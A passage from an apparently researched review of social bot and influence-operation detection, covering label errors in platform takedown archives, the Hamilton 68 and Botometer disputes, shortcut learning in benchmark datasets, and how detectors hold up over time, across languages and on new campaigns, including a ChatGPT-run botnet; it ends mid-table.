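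An archive also contains only accounts that the platform found, and the platform can miss many. In the 2017 study, Twitter had suspended only 180 (3.7%) of the 4,918 newer spambots, which the researchers had found from public data and which were used for commercial spam and campaign promotion. Labeling only suspended accounts as bots would have counted the other 4,738 as human.

Operation accounts missing from the archive make a good detector look less accurate than it is. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, tested a method on Twitter discussions of four topics in which five operations from three countries had taken part. In each discussion, the operations' accounts were much less than 1% of the total. Tests of this kind usually count every account outside the archive as a negative. Suppose a discussion has 100,000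 accounts, of which 500 are in the archive and another 500 belong to an undiscovered operation. A detector that flags exactly those 1,000 accounts makes no mistakes, but its measured precision is 50%. This can happen in practice. Smith and colleagues note that Russia and Iran both ran accounts posing as Black Lives Matter supporters in 2017, so a test using an archive of only one country's accounts would count the other's as negatives.

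Archives can also make weak detectors look good. Many takedowns relied on near-simultaneous link sharing, so a detector that looks for it will score well on archived networks. That score does not show how well the detector finds operations that avoid the pattern, because they are less likely to be archived.

Platforms sometimes attribute accounts to the wrong operation. In 2019, Twitter removed more than 200 accounts from its published set of Internet Research Agency accounts after concluding that they belonged to a network in Venezuela. The correction would hardly affect a test of whether a detector recognises influence operations in general, because the accounts were still part of one. It matters much more for a detector of Russian operations, and for studies that had already used the first version of the set.

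In their review of misconceptions, Cresci and colleagues describe both platform removals and manual annotation as proxies that make the ground truth less reliable. They also cite later removals as confirmation that earlier bot studies were accurate. These positions are compatible if the platform acted independently of the research, because removing an account that researchers had flagged then supports that flag. The removals provide no evidence about accounts that both the platform and the researchers missed.

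### Hamilton 68

A list of accounts is even harder to assess when nobody outside the project can see it. In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched an online dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the alliance linked to Russian influence efforts. The alliance did not publish the list, but journalists often cited the dashboard as evidence that Russian bots were promoting a topic.

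In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard, which he called a media fraud. Twitter staff had identified the accounts it followed, and Yoel Roth, who later became the company's head of trust and safety, had concluded that they were neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots. Roth objected that the dashboard would lead people to treat conversations among American conservatives as Russian activity.

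The alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. Its 2017 description of the method listed three groups: accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, openly pro-Russian users, and people who eagerly repeated Russian media themes, perhaps without realising it. The alliance said it had tried to correct journalists who ignored these distinctions.

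Much of the dispute depends on what the list was supposed to contain. An American who often shared stories from Russian state media belonged on it by the alliance's definition, but was a false positive to a reader who thought it was a list of Russian bots. The alliance's defence is therefore sound for its written method but weaker for its presentation, because a dashboard that combines Russian operatives with sympathetic Americans can't show which of them made a hashtag popular. Twitter's verdict was not ground truth either, because a skilled operative would also try to look American to Twitter. Because the list was secret, no independent researcher could check either side's claims.

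### The dispute over Botometer's false positives

One long argument over labels concerns Botometer. In 2019, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, by Gallwitz and Kreil, reported that it flagged as bots 60 of 515 accounts of members of the German parliament, 7 of 68 Nobel laureates and a third of the 396 staff of the press agency dpa. In 2018, it had flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added these accounts to the training data. If so, the Congress accounts could no longer be used to test how Botometer classifies accounts it was not trained on.

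Botometer's makers argued, in a reply through Cresci and colleagues, that public figures are an unrepresentative sample and that staff often use software to run these figures' accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil had themselves accepted that hand-picked lists can't show how reliable a tool is in practice, so their 2022 paper examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary use.

They sorted the 270,572 flagged followers of German parties by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts. They looked at the timing of posts, the software used to send them and conversations with other users, and concluded that none of the accounts was a bot. More than 20% had posted only one tweet. They also obtained the 197,971 accounts that another team had flagged in a study of vaccine tweets, and took every 1,500th. Eleven of these 132 accounts no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining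 121 to be people with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and scientists. The other five used some automation, but none of them spread criticism of vaccines.

Cresci and colleagues objected that the German check was not a replication, because it used a different version of Botometer and a different set of followers. They also said that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged accounts, ignored suspended ones, published no labelling rubric and counted cross-posting accounts as human. They added that a test of one tool could not discredit a whole field.

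The objection that the sample was only 0.04% of the population is the weakest of these, because an estimate's margin of error depends on the size of the sample, not on its share of the population. If the labels were right, finding no bots among 109 accounts makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of the flagged accounts were bots. The objection to the labels is stronger, but precision stays low even if the doubtful accounts are counted as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts in the German sample that had posted through other apps or games, and counting all eight as bots would raise the precision from zero to 7%. In the vaccine sample, counting all 11 missing accounts as bots would raise it from 4% to 12%. The true figures could be higher if, as Cresci and colleagues say, some of the accounts labelled human had been suspended.

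Low precision in the vaccine study is compatible with a fairly good detector. Botometer had flagged 3.9% of 5.1 million accounts. If it caught 80% of the automated accounts and only 5 in 121 flags were right, about 0.2% of all the accounts were automated and its specificity was about 96%. Most flags would then have been wrong because bots were rare. Rarity can't explain the German result, because Botometer flagged more than half of the followers. If hardly any of them were bots, its specificity there was below 50%. Many of these followers rarely tweeted, and Botometer's website later added a warning that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

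Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that social bot research as a whole is fundamentally flawed. They inspected only flagged accounts, so their samples contain no evidence about bots that Botometer missed. But Botometer's maintainer, Kai-Cheng Yang, largely agrees with them that counting flagged accounts doesn't give the number of bots. When Elon Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that 33% of visible Twitter accounts were false or spam, Yang told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. He also advised against treating every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot.

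### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose a population of 100,000 accounts has 15% bots, and the reference labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The labels would identify 13,500 of the 15,000 bots correctly and mislabel 4,250 of the 85,000 humans as bots, for a total of 17,750 accounts labeled "bot".

A perfect detector would flag exactly the 15,000 real bots. Only 13,500 of those flags match the labels, so its precision appears to be 13,500 / 15,000, or 90%, and its recall appears to be 13,500 / 17,750, or 76%. All of the measured errors come from the labels. The detector's apparent precision equals the labels' sensitivity, and its apparent recall equals the labels' precision. Apparent recall is therefore much lower when bots are rare. If 1% of the accounts were bots and the labels had the same error rates, 900 bots and 4,950 humans would be labeled as bots, and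 the perfect detector's recall would appear to be 15%.

A high score measured against bad labels is a safe minimum for a detector's real accuracy only if the detector and the labels make unrelated mistakes. Otherwise, bad labels can make the detector look better than it is. For example, suppose a detector is exactly as good as the labels, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. In the earlier population with 15% bots, its real recall is 90% and its real precision is 76%, but the measured figures depend on how many of its mistakes are also mistakes in the labels.

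| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real performance | 90% | 76% |
| Measured, with unrelated mistakes | 70% | 70% |
| Measured, with four-fifths of mistakes shared | 94% | 94% |
| Measured, with all mistakes shared | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the detector misses 1,200 of the 1,500 bots labeled "human" and flags 3,400 of the 4,250 humans labeled "bot". These 4,600 mistakes count as correct because they match the labels. The detector's measured F1 is 0.94, while a perfect detector scored against the same labels gets only 0.82, so a developer who chose between them by F1 would pick the less accurate one.

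Labels and detectors are likely to share mistakes when they depend on the same information. If annotators distrust accounts with no photograph and digits in the name, a detector that learns from their labels will flag those accounts too. In TwiBot-22, classifiers that used an account's age and number of followers helped to produce the labels, so a detector with the same features can reproduce their errors. Datasets can also contain accidental patterns, unrelated to automation, that a detector can use to predict the labels. A published score can be too low or too high, and the score alone does not show which. Finding out requires evidence about the labels that does not depend on the same clues, such as a platform's login records or accounts the researchers created themselves.

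## What high benchmark scores measure

A developer usually trains a detector on part of a labelled dataset and tests it on the rest. The test accounts are new to the detector, but the same people collected them in the same way as the training accounts. If their method created a difference between the bots and the humans, a detector can score well by learning that difference. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut fails on accounts that other people collected without creating the same difference.

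### How far one question goes

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for such marks in 11 public Twitter datasets from 2011 to 2020. These were the standard benchmarks at the time, and the researchers found 58 papers that used at least one. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree that classified each account with at most four yes-or-no questions, using only the kinds of information that the best published detector for that dataset had used. A tree this small is easy to read, so they could see why it worked.

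The cresci-2017 dataset, from the study in which crowd workers missed most of the newer spambots, has 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans, so always answering "bot" would be 76% accurate. A decision tree with a single test, whether the account had used the word "earthquake", was 98% accurate, because the humans had generally used it and the bots had not. The best published detector, a neural network, was close to 100% accurate.

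The word "earthquake" distinguished the human accounts because of how researchers had found them. The 2017 study described these accounts as random users who had answered a question. When Hays and colleagues looked up several of them, they found tweets about an earthquake and replies from an automated account asking for more information. The dataset's creators later confirmed that the human accounts came from an earlier project that used Twitter to monitor natural disasters. The spambots and bought followers had little reason to mention earthquakes.

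On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account was 82% accurate. The best published detector was 87% accurate, and always answering "bot" was 56% accurate. The collectors started from well-known, verified users and followed links outwards, which probably brought in many more verified accounts. They automatically labelled every verified account "human", but discarded other accounts if the crowd workers disagreed too much.

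In caverlee-2011, a dataset collected with honeypots, an account's creation date was an important clue to whether it was spam. The honeypots ran for about eight months, and very few of the spam accounts they caught were more than a month old when collection began. A decision tree with two levels of questions was 91% accurate on this dataset.

Hays and colleagues list a best published accuracy for ten of the datasets, and their trees came within ten percentage points of it on nine. On the tenth, rtbust-2019, their tree was 22 points behind. The collectors had identified this dataset's bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets. The best detector used the same clue, the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have.

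### Testing on someone else's accounts

If simple rules score well because bots are easy to recognise, a detector trained on one dataset should work on others. Hays and colleagues checked this by training a random forest, which can learn more complicated patterns than a small tree, on each dataset and testing it on all the others. They used only the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists, which nearly all the datasets included. Most pairs gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Some were well below 0.5, which can happen if the bots are very active and the humans quiet in one dataset, and the reverse is true in the other. Results were similar when they used every feature that a pair had in common.

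A single dataset may be too narrow to learn from, so they also trained forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. The table compares the results with those of the small trees, which were trained on the left-out dataset itself and often had more features. It omits pan-2019, which consists largely of accounts from the other datasets.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy of a small tree trained on it | Balanced accuracy of a forest trained on the others |
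|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 (TwiBot-20) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| stock-2018 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

On seven of the ten datasets, the forest scored between 0.52 and 0.62. Two of the three exceptions, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, can be explained by shared accounts. All the bots in cresci-2015 are the 3,351 bought followers that also appear in cresci-2017, so leaving out one dataset still left these bots in the training data. Hays and colleagues suggest that the forest did better on the third, midterm-2018, because the same research group collected it in a similar way. That explanation is less convincing, since midterm-2018 came from the Botometer team and the other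 two from Cresci's group.

Shared accounts also help to explain the forest's strange result on yang-2013. Its plain accuracy was only 32% and its balanced accuracy was 0.62, which implies that it flagged about 99% of the 1,000 bots and about 75% of the 10,000 humans as bots. All of the bots are also in cresci-2017, so the forest had been trained on them, but the humans were unlike those in its training data.

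Botometer uses a separate forest for each kind of bot, on the theory that detectors fail on new datasets because these contain different kinds of bots. Hays and colleagues therefore looked at datasets containing the same kind of bot, and found that small decision trees could identify which dataset a bot came from. A single question distinguished two sets of bought followers with 97% accuracy. For seven sets of spammers, the balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. One set tweeted mostly in Italian, for example, and the accounts in another had liked several tweets, which other spammers rarely did. Training on more datasets of this sort would give a detector more of these features to learn, but the next botnet might not have any of them.

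### Leaving out a whole botnet

In *LOBO* (2018), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues had already tested detectors on botnets (groups of bots under one operator) that were missing from the training data. They gathered over 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Some groups were single botnets, and others were collections such as accounts caught by honeypots. To collect human accounts, they started with one real user, then added the accounts that user followed, the accounts those people followed, and so on, assuming that people rarely follow bots.

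Their best classifier was 97.8% accurate after a random split, in which 70% of each group went into training and 30% into the test. Three very large groups dominated that figure, so the researchers repeated the test with 500 bots from each of the larger groups and as many humans as bots, and accuracy was still 93.9%. They then removed one group at a time from the training data and measured the share of its bots that the classifier flagged. The average was 57.5%, but the classifier caught 98% of a botnet that lured users to blacklisted websites, 62% of the Star Wars bots, 2% of a group that spammed job offers and less than 1% of one group of social spambots.

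The last group shows why the random split gave a misleadingly high score. In a further experiment, the classifier flagged 0.8% of these spambots with none of them in its training data, 72% with eight and 95% with 32. A random split of 500 accounts puts about 350 of them into training, far more than the classifier needs to recognise the rest.

A random split measures how well a detector finds more members of a botnet it was trained on. This is useful to a platform that has caught a few dozen accounts and wants to find the others. A researcher who runs a detector on the followers of a political party also needs it to flag botnets that nobody has discovered, so the leave-one-botnet-out score is a better guide. Even that score may overstate how well the detector finds undiscovered botnets, because the test includes only botnets that somebody managed to find.

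Echeverría and colleagues left out bots but not humans, who all came from the same crawl of English-speaking users. Their 57.5% is an average sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how many people from other populations the classifier would flag. The yang-2013 result suggests that wrongly flagging people can be the larger problem.

### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues answered Hays and colleagues in *Demystifying Misconceptions*. They agree that many datasets contain biases, that supervised detectors (which learn from labelled accounts) generalise poorly, and that a score on accounts held back from training is only a proxy for performance on unknown bots. They dispute Hays and colleagues' method and the scope of the conclusions.

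The simple trees used leaked information, because collectors had used verification to select and label the accounts in TwiBot-20. A tree that relies on verified status therefore exploits the collection method and would be useless elsewhere. Hays and colleagues make the same point and warn that their trees are not meant as bot detectors. More elaborate detectors can exploit the same leak. Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk (2022), in *Evaluation of social bot detection models*, list verified status among the ten features of one published detector. A shortcut that is obvious in a tree with one question can go unnoticed in a large neural network.

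Cresci and colleagues also call it unfair to compare a decision tree that specialises in one dataset with general detectors. The complaint is partly fair when the comparison is with a detector built for many kinds of bots, which should not be expected to learn the quirks of each dataset. It does not apply to cresci-2017, where the tree was compared with a neural network that had also been trained on accounts from that dataset.

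A stronger objection is that Hays and colleagues criticised the whole field after testing only supervised detectors, so their experiments provide no evidence about methods that look for groups of accounts behaving alike. But these methods can also score much lower on other data. Torusdağ and colleagues re-ran an unsupervised detector from Cresci's group, which turns each account's timeline into a string of letters, like DNA, and flags accounts that share long stretches. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, yet the detector scored 0.95 on the original paper's data and only 0.45 and 0.31 on two other combinations of similar datasets.

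Cresci and colleagues further argue that nobody can build an unbiased and comprehensive dataset of bots. Bots in the same botnet resemble each other because one operator made them, and no dataset can include botnets that nobody has found. This seems right, and it means that more careful collection would not solve the problem of unknown bots. But it does not explain the marks on the human accounts, which have no common operator. "Earthquake" and verification marked those accounts because of choices that the collectors could have made differently or at least reported.

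The charge that Hays and colleagues hid earlier work is weak. In their reply, Cresci and colleagues name five publications that the paper supposedly omitted, but it cites at least two of them, as well as Echeverría and colleagues. The reply also accuses the paper of implying that bot researchers consider the problem solved, but the paper says they do not. Cresci and colleagues are right that poor generalisation was already known. Hays and colleagues added an explanation, tracing high scores to particular decisions about data collection.

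The main claim of Hays and colleagues still holds after the reply, because both sides accept that a high score on these benchmarks does not show that a detector works on other bots. Their title is only about the datasets. Their experiments do not establish how badly a tool such as Botometer does in practice, because Hays and colleagues never ran it, and their forests had four features while Botometer has more than 1,000.

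More features help, but unevenly. Torusdağ and colleagues reproduce a cross-dataset test that the Botometer team published for an earlier version of its tool. The test covers 42 pairings of seven datasets, with one dataset used for training and another for testing. The AUC ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, with 11 pairings above 0.9 and another 11 below 0.6. In ten of the 11 best pairings, the humans in the test set were accounts that Twitter had verified, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary users.

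### What newer detectors report

All the scores above were measured on accounts that are at least six years old, and a paid subscription to X now buys the verification mark that once meant an account was "human". Developers still use some of the same datasets. *RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 99.1% on Cresci-15 (the cresci-2015 of the table above), 87.9% on TwiBot-20 and 91.2% on MGTAB, a newer Twitter benchmark. These are the best results for each dataset among several variants of the method.

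The figure for TwiBot-20 is six points higher than the 82% that Hays and colleagues got from one question. Four of the 12 rival detectors in the same comparison scored 80.2% or less. An accuracy in the high eighties on this dataset is therefore much less impressive than it looks, even if the labels are correct.

TwiBot-22, which was not among the 11 benchmarks, is also still in use. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) tests its method on both TwiBot datasets, Cresci-15 and MGTAB. It uses ten-fold cross-validation, which splits each dataset into ten parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. The detector is therefore always tested on accounts from the same dataset it was trained on. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) cites reported state-of-the-art results on TwiBot-22 for BotBR, a 2025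 system. Verification was one of the rules used to help label TwiBot-22, so a detector can also score higher on that dataset by learning the rule.

*SAHG* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested its detector on MGTAB and on two datasets of bots that write with language models, Fox8-23 and BotSim-24, the second of which is simulated. The detector was 99.3% accurate on Fox8-23, but 11 of the 13 other detectors tested also scored above 95%, despite very different designs. One possible reason is that a simple feature of the data distinguishes the bots from the humans, and a small decision tree would be an easy way to look for it.

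The most thorough recent held-out test is in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. On Fox8-23, a random forest that used profile data had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans) of only 0.23.

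They also trained several graph neural networks, which learn from accounts and the links between them, on Cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-20. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes four of these networks, both trained and tested on TwiBot-20.

| Network | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 after training on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 after training on Cresci-2015 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.6% | 56.1% |
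| GAT | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| BotRGCN | 84.7% | 62.7% |
| RGT | 86.6% | 69.9% |

The drop is between 16 and 22 points, but this is approximate because two teams ran the experiments and the results in the last column had standard deviations of 7 to 17 points across runs. A broader training set might also have produced a smaller drop, since all the bots in Cresci-2015 are bought followers. Even so, GCN did no better on average than always answering "bot".

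Qiao and colleagues' own detector did better, with 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox8-23. A language model first summarises each account's posts by theme, tone and style, so that accounts from different datasets share a format. During training, a second network predicts which dataset an account came from, and the detector learns to avoid the features that make this possible. Training also makes the detector represent bots from different datasets more similarly, and likewise humans. Without these two training steps, accuracy fell to 77.1% on TwiBot-20 and 93.7% on Fox8-23.

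These results show that detectors can apply some of what they learn to a new dataset, at least when they train on many older ones. But a detector could also score well on a new dataset by using a shortcut that works on both the old and new data. The 13 training datasets include Celebrity-2019 and Verified-2019, which consist entirely of verified accounts labelled "human". A detector could learn from them that verified accounts are human, and this rule would also work on TwiBot-20, because its collectors labelled verified accounts as human too. Scoring the detector separately on unverified accounts would show how much of the 79.8% depends on this rule.

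## Accuracy over time, across languages and on other platforms

Detectors often fail on another research group's dataset, even when both datasets come from the same platform. In practice, people use detectors on data that differs even more from the training data, because it is years newer, in languages that are rare in the training data, or from a different platform. Machine learning researchers call this difference a distribution shift. How much accuracy a detector loses depends on what has changed.

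### Three kinds of distribution shift

- The accounts change. A detector that learned from people who tweet every day may have to score the followers of a German political party, many of whom hardly ever tweet. The features mean the same as before, but the detector has seen few accounts like these.
- The prevalence changes. A detector tested where 15% of accounts are bots may run on a population where 1% are.
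- The link between behaviour and status changes. Twitter's verification mark became much weaker evidence of a real person once the company began to sell it.

A change in prevalence alone alters precision but not AUC, and an analyst who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. A change in the link between behaviour and status can do more harm, because a detector may start to rank people above bots. If the accounts have changed, the detector may lose little or all of its accuracy, and usually only a test on the new accounts will show how much.

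Different kinds of shift often occur together, and a platform can cause one even when users do nothing. In 2019, for privacy reasons, Twitter set a data field called geo_enabled to "false" by default. Yang and colleagues describe the field as an important feature for bot detection. Every detector that used it lost that information, although the accounts themselves had not changed.

Testing on random splits of one dataset doesn't show how accuracy changes over time, across languages or on other platforms. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends training detectors on data from past elections and testing them on current discussion, or training on X and testing on Mastodon.

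### Why a ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity, specificity and precision also depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both ordinary accounts and bots, averaging 0 for ordinary accounts and 2 for bots. The developer sets the threshold at 1.645, which flags 5% of ordinary accounts. On a second platform, both people and bots post in a way that raises their scores by 2.

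| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 5% | 64% |
| Bots flagged | 64% | 99% |
| Precision if 15% are bots | 69% | 21% |

The classifier still ranks accounts as well as before, but the old threshold no longer works. Someone with time to check 100 accounts by hand can still start with the 100 highest scores, but counting the bots or acting on flags automatically requires a new threshold.

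### Botometer over three months and in two languages

The most detailed study of how a detector's scores vary over time is by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, whose prevalence figures appeared earlier. It tested Botometer's third version, which was current in 2019, so its numbers are out of date. They chose accounts that a person could classify easily: 516 German members of parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 self-declared bots, most of which posted in English, and 27 German-language bots. They added 2,161 accounts from a dataset that Botometer's developers had labelled and used for training, for a total of 4,134. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, a script requested every account's score at midnight each day.

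They mostly used the "universal" score, which leaves out features that depend on the language of the tweets. The last column shows the area under the precision-sensitivity curve after they resampled each group to contain 15% bots.

| Accounts compared | AUC | Area under precision-sensitivity curve |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and self-declared bots | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The developers' own labelled accounts | 0.86 | 0.58 |
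| German politicians and self-declared bots | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and German-language bots | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The two rows with self-declared bots use the same 928 bots, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Language is the most obvious of at least three possible explanations. Another is that the classifier may give inactive accounts high scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found that only one used any automation, to copy Facebook posts to Twitter, while most of the others were largely inactive. The American result may also be inflated, because Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added members of Congress to the training data by May 2019, during this three-month test.

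Botometer's second score, which does use English-language features, gives a clearer sign of a language effect. It raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90 on the developers' accounts but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.68 on German politicians and German-language bots. The German comparison included only 27 bots, so its margin of error is wide.

The tool did worse at classifying accounts with a threshold than at ranking them. At a threshold of 0.76 with 15% bots, the precision of 0.59 and sensitivity of 0.2 given earlier were for all the accounts together, but for German politicians and self-declared bots they were 0.24 and 0.1. These figures imply that the tool flagged about 5.6% of the German politicians, compared with about 2.5% of all the human accounts. The threshold came from a study of German party followers, the kind of population on which it did badly.

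Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots were above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 22.2% of the German-language bots, 13.9% of the developers' bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. Botometer used an account's most recent tweets, so new posts could change its score. These percentages include even accounts that only moved between 0.75 and 0.77. But only about a tenth of the self-declared bots were above the threshold overall, so a study done on a different day could have flagged a noticeably different set.

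Researchers disagree over how to use such scores. Yang and colleagues consider it more informative to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups than to count accounts above an arbitrary threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions because they can differ even between groups made up entirely of humans. In their data, German politicians scored closer to the bots than American politicians did, so comparing distributions would have suggested more automation in the German parliament. The method avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it still requires the detector to treat both groups alike.

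### What became of Botometer

The fourth version, released in 2020, used more training data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it performed better overall, but maintained that it still lacked adequate training data for other languages and that its scores could vary over time. According to Yang and colleagues, the new training data included the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study. Accurate scores on those accounts would therefore no longer show that the problem had gone away.

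A smaller tool, BotometerLite, came out at the same time and used only the profile information that Twitter attached to each tweet. That information described the profile at the moment of the tweet, so the tool could score an account as it had been in the past, which the full version could not. Its developers noticed that some of their eight candidate training datasets contradicted each other, so they tried every combination and kept five.

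Botometer is now only an archive because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Its scores are more than three years old and can't reflect anything an account has done since. Someone else may also control the account now. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on accounts that abruptly changed identity and purpose. Changes like these can make old labels out of date as well as old scores.

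### Operations that the detector has not seen

The more important question for detectors of influence operations is whether they recognise the next operation. *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this. Its detector judged posts only by features of their content that a person could interpret. The data covered Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan activity on Twitter aimed at the United States, and Russian activity on Reddit.

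The researchers set five prediction tasks and ran 463 experiments. In one task, they trained the detector on a campaign's posts from one month and tested whether it could find the same campaign's posts from the next. It consistently distinguished them from ordinary users' posts, according to the researchers' own account, TRAILS's *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, on the website of a University of Maryland institute. The researchers suggest that an operation can have influence only by saying something new, which is easy to spot, or by repeating a great deal of what users already say.

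The month-to-month task involves little shift, since the operators, the topics and often the accounts carry over. In a research summary from Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public and international affairs, the researchers warn that somebody must already have identified recent activity by the campaign, and that the combination of features that gives it away changes over time and between campaigns.

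Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested what happens without that head start. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's takedown archives, published between October 2018 and February 2021. They trained detectors on 12 campaigns and held back the eight most recent for testing. Some of the eight came from actors also in the training data, such as Russia and Iran, and the others came from new actors. The ordinary accounts matched the operations' accounts in topic and activity. Each test set was half operation accounts and half ordinary ones, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of 0.5.

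| Detector and what it uses | Campaigns it trained on | Later campaign, known actor | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, account behaviour | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT, text of the posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, how posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MetaTroll, text with a module for each campaign | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
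| Coordination graph, similarity between accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter, similarity between accounts plus text | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The six detectors scored within nine points of each other on accounts from the training campaigns, but their scores spanned 35 points on a new actor's later activity. A developer choosing between BERT and the network that follows how posts spread would have picked BERT based on the training campaigns, but BERT did worse on all the other tests. The two detectors that compare accounts with each other held up best.

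Some of the loss may come from thresholds. On a balanced test, a detector that flags every account or none gets a macro-F1 of 0.33. The random forest's 0.37 is close to that, so it may still have ranked accounts reasonably well but had nearly all of them on one side of its threshold. The F1 score alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

Tian and Rizoiu therefore also ran a test with the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts. Their own detector, trained on the same 12 campaigns, found 90% of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts in Twitter's 2018 archive, which was part of its training data, but only 42% of the accounts in an archive from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It seems to have missed many GRU accounts because it had learned to flag rapid, emotional retweeting, whereas they posted original dispatches about the war in Syria. Only 14% of the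 GRU accounts' tweets were retweets, compared with 38% for the IRA, and 87% came from Twitter's ordinary web client or web app.

A second version, also trained against simulated operations, found 73% of the GRU accounts. It scored 0.81 on new actors, hardly different from IOHunter's 0.79 given the variation between runs. Even at 73% sensitivity, a flag is weak evidence about any one account. If 1% of accounts in a discussion belonged to the operation, about 7% of flags would be correct at that sensitivity and a false positive rate of 10%.

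Recent training data matters too. The version without simulated operations had an F1 of 0.74 on campaigns from 2021 when trained on data from 2018 to 2020, but only 0.55 when the 2020 data was left out. Alizadeh and colleagues' warning about recent activity therefore seems to apply to detectors that use more than content.

Nobody can test a detector on every new operation, so it would help to predict where it is likely to fail. Tian and Rizoiu measured the distance between two groups of accounts using the emotion, type and timing of their posts. The measure needs no labels for individual accounts, but the accounts must already be grouped. Across 18 pairs of training and test groups, detectors tended to do worse at larger distances, with a rank correlation of −0.58. But the GRU was the group nearest to the IRA, and the detector missed its accounts most often. The measure can therefore help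 decide which groups to test first, but it can't show that a nearby group is safe to skip.

The test used only campaigns that Twitter had found, and Tian and Rizoiu kept only those with at least 60% English posts. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* has the same language limit. This 2023 paper tested a behaviour-based detector on several countries' operations in the 2020 US election discussion. Most of the accounts belonged to campaigns linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, but 90% of their tweets were in English. Testing across countries can therefore reveal little about accuracy in other languages.

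### Accounts run by AI

Language models change the accounts that detectors have to judge, and they may also break the link between some features and automation. Yang and colleagues list the features that best identified each kind of bot in cresci-2017. For the older spambots, the top feature was variation in adjective use, and for fake followers it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. A language model can write posts as varied as ordinary human text, so adjective use should become a weaker clue, but better writing need not change the follower ratio.

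Ariyarathne and colleagues tested several coordination detectors on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams, and on 32 state-backed campaigns from Twitter's archives. Each test had equal numbers of positive and ordinary accounts.

| What the detector looks for | F1 on the ChatGPT botnet | Mean F1 on 32 state campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that retweet the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
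| Accounts that post at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Accounts that use the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| How an account's behaviour changes over time | 0.94 | 0.88 |

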